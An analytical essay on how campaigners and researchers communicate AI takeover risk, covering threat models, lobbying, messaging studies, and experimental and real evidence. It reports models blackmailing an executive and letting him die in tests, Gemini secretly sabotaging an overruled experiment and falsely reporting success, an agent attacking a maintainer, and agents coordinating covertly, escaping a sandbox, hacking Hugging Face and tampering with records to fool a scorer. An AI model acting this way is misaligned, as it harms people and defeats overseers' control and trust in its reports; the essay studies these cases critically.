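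By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. The two numbers count different groups of people, so they don't show that her success rate had doubled to about 70 percent. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that supporters introduced their colleagues and that constituents wrote to their MPs. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 each new one took less effort. The sentence about extinction stayed the same throughout, so much of the growth probably came from lawmakers seeing people they trusted sign.

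Two parts of the pitch did change. García Martínez began mentioning practical next steps earlier, after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what one person could do about such a large problem. ControlAI also moved from asking for regulation to arguing for a ban on superintelligence. Many threat models support some regulation of powerful AI, but a ban requires an argument that nobody can build superintelligence safely, so lawmakers now have more reason to ask how things would go wrong. The 100 signatures shouldn't be counted as support for a ban, because the text asks only for regulation, though some MPs have since called for a ban.

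She tells every party the same thing and warns that lawmakers stop trusting an advocate whose story changes with the audience. Her approach is stricter than the advice from the Foreign Office visit, which was to choose an answer to "just unplug it" partly based on who is asking.

Other activists have copied her methods without her caution about evidence. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, written for people who lobby American officials, sets aside five minutes of a half-hour meeting to cover who is concerned and tells users not to lead with doom. It repeats the one-in-three figure with no caveat and describes the British briefings as congressional. It also suggests answering the objection "Experts disagree" by saying that even the lowest estimates of the risk are around 10 percent. That is false, since some researchers see no existential threat, and a calm tone makes the error harder to notice.

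### Amodei's middle course

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement and later wrote an essay about what could go wrong. The essay, published on January 26, 2026, is about 20,000 words long, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets himself rules about tone before he describes any danger. He wants to avoid "doomerism," by which he means quasi-religious thinking about AI risk as well as the belief that doom is inevitable. He also wants to admit uncertainty and keep government intervention as "surgical" as possible. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash, and hopes a sober, factual case will survive changes in fashion.

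Amodei then asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in the world around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and ten times as fast as anyone else. He accepts that such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Having no bodies would not stop it, because it could use existing robots, design new ones, or work through people it had never met. He spends only a paragraph on the lack of bodies, though Timothy B. Lee rejects takeover stories on that point. For Amodei, the open question is whether the AIs would want to take over.

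Amodei rejects two confident views about AI takeover. One is that AI will do only what its makers train it to do, and he replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. The other is that takeover is inevitable, because developers train an AI on a huge variety of tasks, the AI learns that power helps with nearly all of them, and it then seeks power everywhere, at humanity's expense. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He thinks its proponents assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

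He accepts a looser version, in which models behave unpredictably, some of their strange behavior will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. An AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story" to see that this is dangerous.

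He also concedes that rival AIs might not keep each other in check, because companies train them in similar ways and the methods could all fail together. He adds that testing might miss a dangerous model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested.

This threat model gives several reasons why an AI might turn on humanity but hardly any mechanism. Readers don't learn what the AI would do first, who would notice or which safeguard would fail. The breadth also helps readers, though. Amodei gives the seizure of power by a government or company its own category, alongside terrorism, economic disruption and the side effects of rapid change, so his readers hear about a route to takeover that most answers to "just unplug it" leave out.

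Amodei's vagueness about mechanism also fits the policies he supports. If nobody knows which fault will appear, it makes sense to begin with laws that make companies publish what they find, and to write stricter rules once the evidence is more specific. He supports such laws, along with limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable," because those countries would carry on. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, though people with no such interest have reached it too.

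The plan to wait for better evidence is the weak point. Amodei says that training probably contains a vast number of traps, and that some may become evident only when it is too late. If he is right, the evidence that would justify strong rules might come too late for the rules to help. He doesn't say how a government should deal with that possibility, beyond taking several kinds of precaution at once.

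Amodei's critics mostly object to how he treats people who are more worried than he is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi complains that Amodei gives people who don't want to listen an easy way out by talking about "autonomy" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies." This is fair criticism of his headings, but the text under them refers plainly to AI taking over the world and exterminating humanity. Zvi also disputes the history, attributing the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. Neither he nor Amodei offers evidence that would settle the dispute.

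Their disagreement about goals is more substantial. Yudkowsky, in a reply that Zvi quotes, says the number of goals makes no difference. He argues that a superintelligence that wants paper clips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paper clips, and that writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. This answers the objection that a single goal is too narrow, but Amodei also doubts that real models pursue any set of goals so systematically. Zvi replies that models' quirks come from their limitations and will disappear as the models become more capable. Observing today's models can't yet confirm or refute that prediction.

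### Making room for every view

Policy analysts can avoid choosing a mechanism by presenting several views of AI side by side. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing book from May 2026, does this for American policymakers. It accompanies a longer report produced with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

The booklet describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a path to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will adopt over decades. It then breaks risk into threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). In the main worked example, attackers use AI to launch cyberattacks faster and with less skill. People who think AI is mostly hype would call the concern overrated, those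 who see it as normal would expect defenses to spread in time, and those who expect superintelligence would want radical changes to regulation.

Loss of control gets only a few lines. The booklet mentions that AI that can improve itself might become uncontrollable, and that people may lose effective control when they have to decide quickly, but it doesn't explain how either would lead to a takeover. Its definition of a threat, which ranges "from governments to terrorist groups," also fits human attackers better than an AI with its own aims, although the booklet later suggests asking whether a proposal treats AI systems themselves as actors.

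Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim want their recommendations to hold up whichever view is right. They propose better testing, early-warning indicators, stronger defenses and more technical expertise in government. That standard excludes any policy that makes sense under only one view, so it is less neutral than it seems.

Suppose an official thinks the superintelligence view has a 10 percent chance of being right. If it is right, the official thinks, humanity has a 50 percent chance of losing control, so the overall risk is 5 percent. If better testing would cut the 50 percent to 45, the overall risk falls to 4.5 percent, and testing would also be useful if the view is wrong. If a halt would cut the 50 percent to 10, the overall risk falls to 1 percent, but there is a 90 percent chance that the halt would be an expensive mistake. The choice depends on how much worse losing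 control would be than halting unnecessarily. Officials who only consider policies that suit every view will choose testing without making that comparison.

The booklet is more useful where it lists questions for anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change their mind and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. These questions apply both to Amodei's plan to wait for stronger evidence and to MIRI's belief that a halt can't wait.

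Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more definite middle position. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a technology like electricity, cars and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). The three later wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which looks for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will matter more. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

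Unlike the briefing book, this position affects which mechanisms seem likely. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A bid for power would need plenty of open-ended skill, such as judging what officials will believe, so a lasting gap would make a sudden takeover harder. Someone who shares Christiano's fears could answer that much AI research is checkable, and that a burst of progress there might close the gap. The three researchers prefer to make society more resilient, which would help against many kinds of harm but would do the least good against an AI strong enough to overpower every defense at once.

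The AI Futures Project objects to an earlier form of this view. It argues against labeling some dangers "speculative risk" and then giving them low priority, which would push takeover down the list before anyone had examined a particular route. Readers should ask for evidence for a middle position as they would for any other. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for analyzing public discussion of AI, treats "normalcy" as one more narrative to criticize, along with hype, doom and denial.

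### The case for bluntness

MIRI considered and rejected the advice to sound moderate. It wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) aims to "shatter" the range of politically acceptable opinion rather than shift it. It gives three reasons. Many people at more diplomatic organizations privately agree with MIRI but water the message down in public, so someone should say it plainly. Audiences are tired of political maneuvering and can tell when someone is manipulating them. And politicians won't take drastic measures unless they understand why they are needed. MIRI admits that it is new to this work and is probably making some mistakes.

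In MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest answer was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting in perhaps three years. The guests had picked a milder mechanism to suit a listener who already believed the stronger one.

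California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who feared extinction would ask mainly for annual reports. He thinks people sense something "fishy" in such a mismatch. He concedes that they both read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it doesn't show which of them was right.

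Soares's best evidence is the reception of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. This is striking for a book with that title, but the sample is small, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote. He doesn't compare the book with a milder one, so he has the same problem as García Martínez.

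Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that MIRI and "incrementalists" like himself differ in what they believe as well as in how they talk. When he was giving out grants, he asked MIRI what it offered that better-connected groups did not, and the answer was "moral clarity." Incrementalists put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent and want to build up transparency, research and public support first. Alexander describes both sides as sincere and observes that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, tested phrases.

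Honesty and effectiveness never seem to conflict, which is convenient for both sides. Alexander comes close to describing a case where they do. He accepts that an international ban on AI might ultimately need military enforcement, as arms control sometimes does, but he would have mentioned this only briefly because hostile critics often quote it. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasized it. Alexander's version would probably have attracted less ridicule, but it would also have made it easier for readers to support the ban without noticing what it might require.

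### What each approach hides

Separating tone from content resolves some of this dispute. Soares says that by cowardice he means leaving out what one believes, and he accepts that an arrogant manner can put people off. Although García Martínez is careful about the order of a briefing, she tells advocates not to hide a belief that humanity faces extinction, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words." She and Soares could agree about nearly everything except when to bring up superintelligence.

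Moderation becomes misleading when it hides the speaker's actual view. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening," but he gives no figure in that discussion, so readers could take him to mean 1 percent or 25 percent. Hendrycks, like MIRI, says that many people in AI have been more worried in private than in public. Both have an incentive to say this because it makes their own view look more popular, but the dinner guests who talked about Iran show how such a gap between private and public worry can arise.

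But advocates can speak plainly without sounding like MIRI. An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and asks for reporting laws is not being evasive, because moderate measures can be a sensible response to a moderate risk. Soares's criticism applies to people who believe roughly what he does but say something weaker. For incrementalists, being blunt would mean stating the 10 percent and admitting that they don't know which route to takeover is most likely.

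Bluntness can also make one mechanism seem more certain than it is. MIRI says that misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone," and readers who then read a single detailed story may become just as certain of that story. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI already planned a short popular book and a separate online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. MIRI is also not blunt about everything. Alexander found it rather cagey about its own estimate of the probability of extinction, which he guessed was about 95 to 99 percent.

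The two approaches leave different gaps in the public record. Blunt warnings contain little about slower outcomes, such as the one some incrementalists fear, in which humanity fades into the background as kings and nobles once did. Moderate warnings cover more kinds of danger but usually leave out the steps leading to them, so outsiders have nothing specific to check. AI 2027, which Alexander helped write, is an exception. When other moderates decline to describe a mechanism, people who want to know how a takeover would happen have to turn to someone more willing to describe one, often someone who expects a sudden takeover by a single AI.

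## Using experiments and real incidents instead of stories

Advocates who don't want to invent a takeover story can describe something an AI system has already done. Barnett and colleagues complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives parables instead of evidence, and an experiment seems to answer that complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares decided what their fictional AI, Sable, would do, whereas researchers who test a real model choose the situation but don't write the model's response. Some people think demonstrations persuade more honestly than fiction, because somebody observed the behavior and others can try to reproduce it.

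Two examples dominate public discussion. In 2025, AI models blackmailed a fictional executive in an experiment, and in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Both events happened, but people still had to decide which behavior to look for, which results to publicize and what to compare them with.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic tested whether AI models would turn against a company that was using them. In the first demonstration, its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer and managed email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. In the company's email, the model found that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had a more global outlook. Seven minutes before the replacement, it sent Johnson a message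 hinting that it knew about the affair.

The researchers then gave a text version of the situation to 16 models from several developers, running each 100 times. In one condition, the model faced replacement by a system with opposing goals. In another, it had no assigned goal and faced replacement by a better system with the same priorities. The share of runs that ended in blackmail varied widely, as the results for these seven models show.

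| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models were not exploiting every secret they came across. But GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to about zero when the goal conflict was removed, so a single percentage depends as much on the prompt as on the model. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96 to 37 percent.

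Anthropic was open about how artificial the setup was. Its researchers tried to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board couldn't be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because its mention suggests that it's meant to be used. They knew of no real case of this kind and said their work didn't suggest that models blackmail people spontaneously.

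Fortune (2025) reported that all the leading models had behaved similarly, and wrongly said that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 percent. Seven of the 16 models had lower rates. Anthropic made this mistake easier to make by opening its write-up with a chart of five popular models, all at 79 percent or above, and putting the full results much further down.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* that the purpose of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is persuasive selection applied to an experiment. It doesn't make the results less true, and Anthropic's write-up gives other reasons for the work, such as finding problems early enough to fix them.

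A less vivid result was more general. In another scenario, the models received an emailed request, supposedly from a rival company, for a military contractor's confidential designs. All 16 models leaked the designs, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. People remember the blackmail result more, probably because they need no technical background to understand a threat to expose an affair.

### What a contrived test can show

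Skeptics can object that researchers rewrite a prompt until a model does something shocking and then publicize that version, while the drafts in which the model accepted its replacement get no headlines. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die in a server room. Seven of the ten models in the published chart did so more than half the time, but Anthropic calls the setup "extremely contrived."

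Defenders reply that contrived tests aren't meant to measure typical behavior. On one account, a language model simulates a character, the helpful assistant, and researchers can learn how that character behaves under pressure only by applying different kinds of pressure. On this view, a strange prompt that reliably produces blackmail helps show which situations lead to which actions, even if hardly any user will ever write it.

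Anthropic's results also suggest that the behavior wasn't just a quirk of Claude. The researchers had tuned their prompts against two Claude models, yet models from Google, OpenAI and xAI misbehaved at similar rates. The results don't rule out the Chekhov's gun explanation, though, since all these models learned from large amounts of human writing and could have picked up the same storytelling habits.

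The test shows that a model can act this way. It can't show how often a model would, because the real-world frequency depends on two numbers and the test estimates only one of them:

Chance of blackmail on a given day = chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail if it does

If an AI office assistant met a situation like Johnson's once in ten million working days, any one company could expect to wait thousands of years for a blackmail attempt, even at a 96 percent rate. A million such assistants would together make roughly one attempt every ten days. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show whether attempts would be rare or regular. To learn more, defenders of contrived tests have suggested timing how long skilled people take to get the behavior out of a model. A model that blackmails someone after five minutes of prompting is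 more worrying than one that needs hundreds of drafts, even if both end up at 96 percent.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 500 runs, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it called the situation real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it called it a test. The researchers concluded that their experiments might understate the danger in a real office. That is possible, but a model's stated reasoning isn't always its actual reasoning. A model might both call a fictional scene real and carry out the blackmail because it is playing along.

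### Newer models

Anthropic has since trained its models out of blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it entirely in the original test. Quoting the 96 percent figure without a date therefore gives an outdated picture of Claude.

A perfect score on one test may not mean much, because developers can train a model on situations that closely resemble it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero partly this way, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Other methods seem to carry over better to new situations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of this material resembled the test.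 Amodei has suggested that an AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, and this result makes that more plausible. Scenarios written to warn people about takeover could conceivably have a similar, small effect on models trained on them, but the experiment didn't test that.

Unlike a story such as Sable's, a demonstration can go out of date, so people who rely on demonstrations need new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for them in simulated workplaces, to provide "concrete anchor points" for threat models that otherwise stay abstract. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on an AI research project and objects to an experiment that would alter how a model represents its own inner states. After the project leader overrules it, Gemini secretly disables the key part of the experiment and reports that the run succeeded. It admits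 what it did only when the leader asks direct questions.

Gemini did something like this in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Several of those ten blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but told the team. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three-quarters. Lynch and colleagues add that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low score may only mean that nobody found a setup that would trigger the behavior. Gemini also remarked more often than any other model that it might be in a test.

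Secretly ruining an experiment is closer than blackmail to a published takeover mechanism, since Agent-4 seems to do much the same in AI 2027. But the Gemini example of this takes several minutes to explain, and few legislators would repeat it to a constituent.

By then, Anthropic's statement that it knew of no real cases was also out of date. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident, outside any experiment, in which a volunteer who maintained a free software project rejected a change proposed by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

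### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger incident soon overshadowed that one. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skill on ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, traces the trouble to May. During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board. By July 8, agents taking ExploitGym had built another one. Over the following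 days, they got into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI.

The July announcement said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal," namely stealing the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes what investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found, describes a different motive. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack,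 most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found the answers, so the effort did not raise their scores.

OpenAI blames impossible tasks for much of this. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it normally uses with ChatGPT can make this kind of attack over 100 times less likely. It found that its monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if they had been on. The company has an interest in saying that its ordinary products are safer, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

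Anyone can check the logic of a scenario, but outsiders know what the agents did mainly because OpenAI chose to let them look, which is a weakness of real incidents as evidence. Greenblatt's team received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13, so its findings don't cover what happened inside OpenAI the following week. The investigators also used one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyze the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

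### How much of a takeover was it?

Many people compared the incident to a takeover or the start of one. Booth (2026) wrote in the *Time* article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real-world example of a loss-of-control scenario. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a post quoted by Platformer that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Cotra thinks agents could soon be able to keep hidden copies running inside an AI company. The copies could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them while the company handed them more of its work, until governments and armed forces also depended on them.

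Comparing the incident with the parts of such a mechanism shows where the resemblance holds.

| Part of a takeover | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acting against the developer's wishes | Yes. Some agents recognized that the attack was unauthorized and carried on. |
| Leaving a restricted environment | Yes. |
| Cooperating across many copies | Yes, but they sometimes disrupted one another's work, and some refused to take part. |
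| Hiding from people | Rarely. Agents tampered with records, but mostly to fool the automatic scorer. |
| Seeking power | Partly. Some agents collected passwords and access for the group, but the wider effort served the test. |
| Surviving attempts to stop them | Only briefly. They rebuilt their message board, but there is no public evidence that they outlasted OpenAI's response. |
| Overcoming a society's defenses | No. |

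The first three rows describe impressive behavior that skeptics had doubted real systems would show unprompted. The other rows contain most of what Timothy B. Lee and Kraus find implausible about takeover stories, especially the idea that an AI could hold on to power once people noticed it. "More than 50% of the way" assumes that progress toward takeover can be measured, but nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. An AI that could complete the first three steps but had almost no chance of completing the last would not be halfway to takeover in any useful sense.

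The row on seeking power needs the most argument. Many threat models predict that even a system with a narrow goal will gather access and resources. Amodei had called one version of that argument vague, but there is now a concrete case in which agents stuck on a hacking test began collecting passwords for the group. A skeptic can still say that the agents were only trying to get a good test score, not to rule, and the case doesn't show that they would have kept the passwords after the test.

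The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned others who worry about misalignment not to claim, as many were doing, that the Hugging Face incident proved current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had never applied those methods to some of the models, and feared that his colleagues would "look foolish when more evidence comes out," according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. In the same post, Scott Alexander objects to the opposite error of taking comfort from the limited damage, since a mild early incident may be followed by worse ones.

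The incident also supports the complaint in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that published stories contain too little blundering. The company in the Sable story is fairly careful, but OpenAI left its monitors off during a test of dangerous abilities and missed warnings for weeks. According to Platformer, Zvi remarked that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose, the humans too blind and stupid."

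### One incident, many lessons

The incident gave people who had spent years warning about rogue AI an answer to the charge that they were describing science fiction. Several of them called it a warning shot or a wake-up call in interviews for *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). One of them, Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, said people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison made the same point in a headline, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Early articles, including Willison's, said the models had been trying to get the test answers. Platformer later corrected its account of the motive, but by then the simpler story had been circulating for more than a month.

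A real event does not come with a policy attached, and people drew very different ones from this one:

- Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety tests, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.
- Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, treated it as poor security. Test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure," she told Booth, and nuclear plants often cut dangerous systems off from the internet physically.
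- Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for AI models that anyone can download and run without restrictions. American models had refused to help his company investigate the attack, and a Chinese open model had agreed.
- Platformer argued for slowing AI development.

Delangue's company promotes open models, so the lesson he draws is good for its business. Alexander points out that the Chinese model only analyzed records after the attackers had taken what they wanted, although admirers described it as a heroic defender. OpenAI had reasons both to be cautious about the incident and to dramatize it, since Kahn and Forlini observe that admitting a model hacked a company by itself is alarming but also a subtle way of boasting about the model. Alexander thinks the theory that the admission was marketing fits badly with OpenAI's decision to pause training, which lost it time and money.

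At least one policy proposal was drafted before the incident used to support it became public. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that their draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill's reporting rules also exclude events that occur during structured testing, so they might not have covered this one. Using a new example to support an existing proposal is normal politics, but it means the attack wasn't what convinced the sponsors that a kill switch was needed.

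The incident may have changed some minds that arguments had not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally," almost the same word the member of Anthropic's team had used. Alexander found this hard to understand, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it.

### What demonstrations leave out

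Researchers can demonstrate a danger most easily when one model does something plainly forbidden and leaves a transcript short enough to read. Reporters need much the same thing, plus a date and a victim. Individual steps in a fast takeover attempt fit these requirements well, because a model can blackmail an executive in an afternoon or break into a company over a weekend.

Experiments and real incidents are poorly suited to showing slow loss of control. Suppose a city hands its planning decisions to AI over ten years, one department at a time, until nobody on the staff can take them back. Managers approve each step, no model disobeys anyone, and no single day's events would make a good headline. Researchers could track the share of decisions that people still make themselves, but a decline of a few points a year is unlikely to feel visceral to anyone. Competition among firms is also hard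 to show this way, because a test of any one system may find nothing wrong with it.

Human power grabs are easier to demonstrate, but the results don't look like rogue AI. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helps a startup founder mislead investors and removes a record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. A small group would need a model that obeys a dishonest boss to seize power, but readers will probably see this example as fraud.

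Disclosure laws reinforce the pattern. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds suit sudden disasters, but a gradual process may never cross them at any one moment. They were too high to require OpenAI to disclose even the Hugging Face attack.

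Almost nobody heard about the slow part of the incident at the time. The first unauthorized message in OpenAI's timeline dates from May 12, and agents kept finding ways to communicate for about eight weeks. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while." The public found out because the agents attacked another company, and that company noticed.

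## Which messages about AI risk move people

Campaigners who publicize a takeover mechanism for its effect on an audience are predicting how that audience will react. Several groups have tested such predictions since 2024, and some now advise campaigners to say little about takeover in public and to talk first about jobs, children or data centers.

A message about AI risk can succeed in four ways. It can make people notice the risk and keep it in mind. It can change their beliefs, such as how likely they think extinction is. It can raise support for a policy, or it can lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or joining a protest. Success in one way doesn't guarantee success in another, since people can believe in a danger and do nothing about it, or support a law against a danger they think unlikely. Most of the studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, but people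 often cite them as if they had measured all four.

### Picking the best and worst message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. A survey in October 2025 showed 1,063 Americans four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times.

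Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They like it because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give all of them high marks. The simplest way to score a message is this:

Score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey. A message chosen as best 700 times and as worst 1,400 times would score −0.2. People chose one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores average about zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive.

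Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which did about equally well however they were worded. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality and mental health did worse, though a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics."

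This test measured what people find compelling, not what they do, because nobody had to sign or send anything. The difference may be large for messages about jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The test also compared topics using short messages of about the same length. The one about the therapist, for example, is a single sentence. A message that short can't explain how an AI would cause extinction, so the low score doesn't show how the same people would react to a full story, such as the Sable story or AI 2027.

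### The case for leading with nearby harms

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, while AI 2027 feels unrealistic to readers who have no feel for exponential growth. They acknowledge inferring all this from research on other topics.

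They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They argue that the film connected to viewers' lives because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a reasonable defense of the third barrier, but the film's effect still weakens the case for the first, because few films have reminded people of their own death more starkly.

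Their evidence on attention comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the British government's AI safety summit that autumn. In August 2025, news coverage of a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot brought a sharp rise in searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI regulation," previously close to zero, rose at the same time. The authors call this evidence illustrative because searches rise and fall with the news.

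They want campaigners to start with harms like these and then widen their demands. Parents angry about chatbots might win safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. The environmental movement grew in a similar way, from separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* makes the same comparison and credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by tying it to traffic pollution.

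Trippenbach and colleagues concede that such a campaign might stop at parental controls. An age limit on chatbots would do nothing about a misaligned system that a company uses only for its own research, like Agent-4 in the story. A testing law would help only if it covered such systems, and parents have no particular reason to insist on that.

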